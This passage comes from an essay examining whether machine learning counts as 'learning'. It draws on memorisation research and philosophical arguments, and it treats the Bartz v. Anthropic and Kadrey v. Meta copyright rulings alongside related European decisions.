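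But that is an average, and a model can store some texts in full at the expense of others. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving open models short passages from books and calculating how likely the models were to continue them word for word. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. The models could reproduce much less of most other books tested. Famous books appear on the web many times, both in quotations and in full, and repetition makes memorising more likely.

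So whether a language model learned or just stored the text differs from one passage to the next. It may have memorised the opening of a famous novel and still be able to continue a letter that nobody has written before.

### Is there a higher standard?

Selmer Bringsjord and three co-authors argued in 2018 that machine learning isn't "real learning", by which they meant the kind schools have expected of mathematics pupils since Euclid. Kodelja lists their three conditions for really learning a function, a rule that turns each whole number into another. The learner must understand the function's definition, be able to produce the right output for every input, and be able to prove those outputs correct.

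They have good reason to demand more than good performance. Suppose the examples are 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. The rule may be x², which gives 16 for 4. But x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits all three examples and gives 22. No finite set of examples can rule out every such alternative, and a test on unseen examples only adds a few more points. A pupil who knows that the function is squaring can work out the answer for a number nobody has asked about and explain why it must be right.

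But hardly anything counts as learning by this standard. A seven-year-old who adds correctly can't prove that her method works, and neither can most adults. The rats in Rescorla and Wagner's field of research would have learned nothing, though almost nobody says that animals don't learn. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept much of this, and also exclude most of what psychologists study as learning. Kodelja replies that they have defined the highest form of human learning, and that something can fall short of it and still be learning.

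Kodelja himself places machine learning on the level of animals and the lower forms of human learning. He reasons that if Samuel's program, which only stored positions, learned as truly as a person who learns by rote, then more advanced programs must be learning too. But he also quotes the philosopher David Hamlyn's view that even a person who learns by rote has to understand what is going on, which weakens the comparison. A single ranking from lower to higher forms of learning also doesn't suit these systems well. AlphaProof can produce formal proofs, which is near the top of Bringsjord's ranking, while a rat can find its way around a new maze after a few visits.

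Some of the 2018 argument is also out of date. Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote that a creative writer learns by producing stories, learning from how people react, and trying again. They found it hard to imagine machine learning ever doing this, but training on human preferences now roughly follows that pattern. They also thought proofs were out of reach. Whether any model understands what it proves is still open to dispute, but they wanted to replace the murky notion of understanding with tests, and newer models have become better at passing tests.

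Anoush Margaryan of Copenhagen Business School objects on different grounds in *Why Machine Learning Is a Misnomer* (2026). She compares the learning and agency that people attribute to algorithms with accounts of human learning from education research and social psychology, and finds that they don't match. In the social-cognitive tradition, whose best-known figure is Albert Bandura, people set goals, plan ahead, monitor their progress and reflect on it. A student who notices she keeps failing fractions can decide to ask for help. In pretraining, developers make such decisions for the model.

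Margaryan is right about that difference, but under the functional definition it is a difference in agency. A baby who comes to expect milk at the sound of footsteps hasn't set a goal or reviewed her progress, yet psychologists of every school would say she has learned. If "genuine" learning has to be agentic, then machine learning is excluded by definition, and the comparison can't add any evidence. Margaryan also examines what follows from using human words for mechanical processes, which is the more important part of her argument and doesn't depend on her definition.

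Vázquez Hernández, who draws on Wittgenstein, concludes that it is legitimate to speak of machines learning, although Wittgenstein's followers often accuse scientists of misusing words. Wittgenstein thought that some words, such as "game", apply to things that share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. A teacher who shows children colour samples and then asks them to find something blue is doing something similar to an engineer who trains a model on labelled examples and tests it on new ones.

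He also lists differences. A pupil who learns algebra already knows how to count and follow instructions, whereas his programs start with nothing. A person who learns to ski can join a team, teach others or give it up because she doesn't enjoy it. By contrast, he calls IBM's Watson Beat, a program that composed music, an instrument in musical life rather than a member of it. If you ask a child why she moved a pawn two squares, she can give a reason, such as that the rules allow it on a pawn's first move. An engineer who asks why a program produced a certain result is looking for a cause, such as a fault in the data.

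The first of these differences held for the small programs in his thesis but doesn't hold for fine-tuning, which relies heavily on what a model acquired in pretraining. The last has also become harder to apply, because a chatbot can state the rule about pawns when asked why it made a move, though its explanation may not describe what produced the move. The difference between members and instruments still stands. On the functional view, it concerns what a learner can do with what it has learned and its relationships with other people, so both cases can still be called learning.

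### When a borrowed word becomes a technical one

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names he called "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, readers may assume that the program understands, although the name has no effect on what the loop does. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 amounted to understanding.

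The same test works for "learning". If we call the training procedure G0034, we can still report that after G0034 the small transformer adds pairs of numbers it never trained on, and that it does so by a general method. These findings don't depend on the name. The claim that a model "learned from its mistake" in a conversation does much worse on this test, because without the word "learned" we can report only that the input got longer.

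The blogger mkremins, in *learning machine learning*, takes up a related point from the AI researcher Philip Agre, that using one word for a human ability and a formal model of it can hide where the two differ. mkremins argues that "learning" in AI has come to mean taking in more and more existing knowledge, and almost nothing else that people do when they learn. This criticism applies more to pretraining than to reinforcement learning.

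Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina, philosophers at Cambridge, advised AI researchers in 2019 to take care with "rich" psychological terms such as "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe. Such terms carry many assumptions that researchers in different fields may not share. "Learning" is safer because psychologists already use it for very simple processes, such as when a sea slug stops reacting to a repeated touch.

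An everyday word can become a harmless technical term when its users have a definition, can agree on when it doesn't apply, and draw no conclusions from its older meaning. In physics, "work" means force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, so a traveller who carries a heavy suitcase along a level platform does no work on it. Physicists don't infer from this that the traveller isn't tired. Among engineers, "learning" usually meets all three conditions. For example, they can all agree that Zhang's networks didn't learn to recognise cats from random labels.

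"Learning" stops being a technical term when someone relies on its older meaning in an argument. One example is "The model learns from books, people are free to learn from books, and so the model's developer is free to use them." The premise about the model is a fact about changing weights, but the conclusion is about rights. AI companies and their supporters have made versions of this argument in court.

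### Training and reading in the courts

American copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", counts in the copier's favour. Training on a book involves making a copy of it, so authors have sued developers over the copies even where a model's output doesn't resemble their books.

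In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer. When the authors objected that Claude would flood the market with competing books, he answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors.

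Without the comparison, Alsup could still have found the training transformative and noted that the authors didn't claim Claude had given users copies of their books. But he would have needed another answer to their point about competition. He ruled against Anthropic on the more than seven million pirated books it had downloaded for a permanent library. That ruling didn't depend on what a model does with a book, since a human reader isn't entitled to a pirated copy either. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, so no appeals court reviewed what Alsup had said about training.

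Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which 13 authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He argued that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. He thought such harm to the market would make training without permission illegal in many cases.

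Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had presented hardly any evidence that Llama's output was hurting sales of their books. He stressed that his decision applied only to the 13 authors who had sued. He also found the training highly transformative, partly because a model repeatedly predicts words and adjusts to the result, which is not how a person reads. That difference helped Meta's case. The two judges disagreed about the analogy, but both ruled for the developer on training.

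The US Copyright Office had rejected the analogy in May 2025, in an advance version of a report on AI training, for two reasons. First, people don't have a general right to copy in order to learn. A student can't copy every book in a library for their education, but has to buy or borrow them. This objection would apply even if training were exactly like human learning. Second, people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training begins with perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

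The second reason holds for the copies used in training, but what a model retains is usually imperfect too, as the figure of 0.02 bits per token suggests. The Office expected that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, and it didn't conclude that training is illegal. It expected the result to depend on the source of the works, the use of the model and the effect on the market. Its report doesn't bind the courts.

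Two European rulings from November 2025 depended on memorisation instead. In Munich, a court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The judges treated the memorised lyrics as copies contained in the model. In London, the High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights didn't store them. Both decisions were open to appeal. The disputes were about what the weights contained after training, so neither court had to decide whether training resembles a person reading or looking at pictures. Measurements like those of Cooper and colleagues can serve as evidence of what weights contain.
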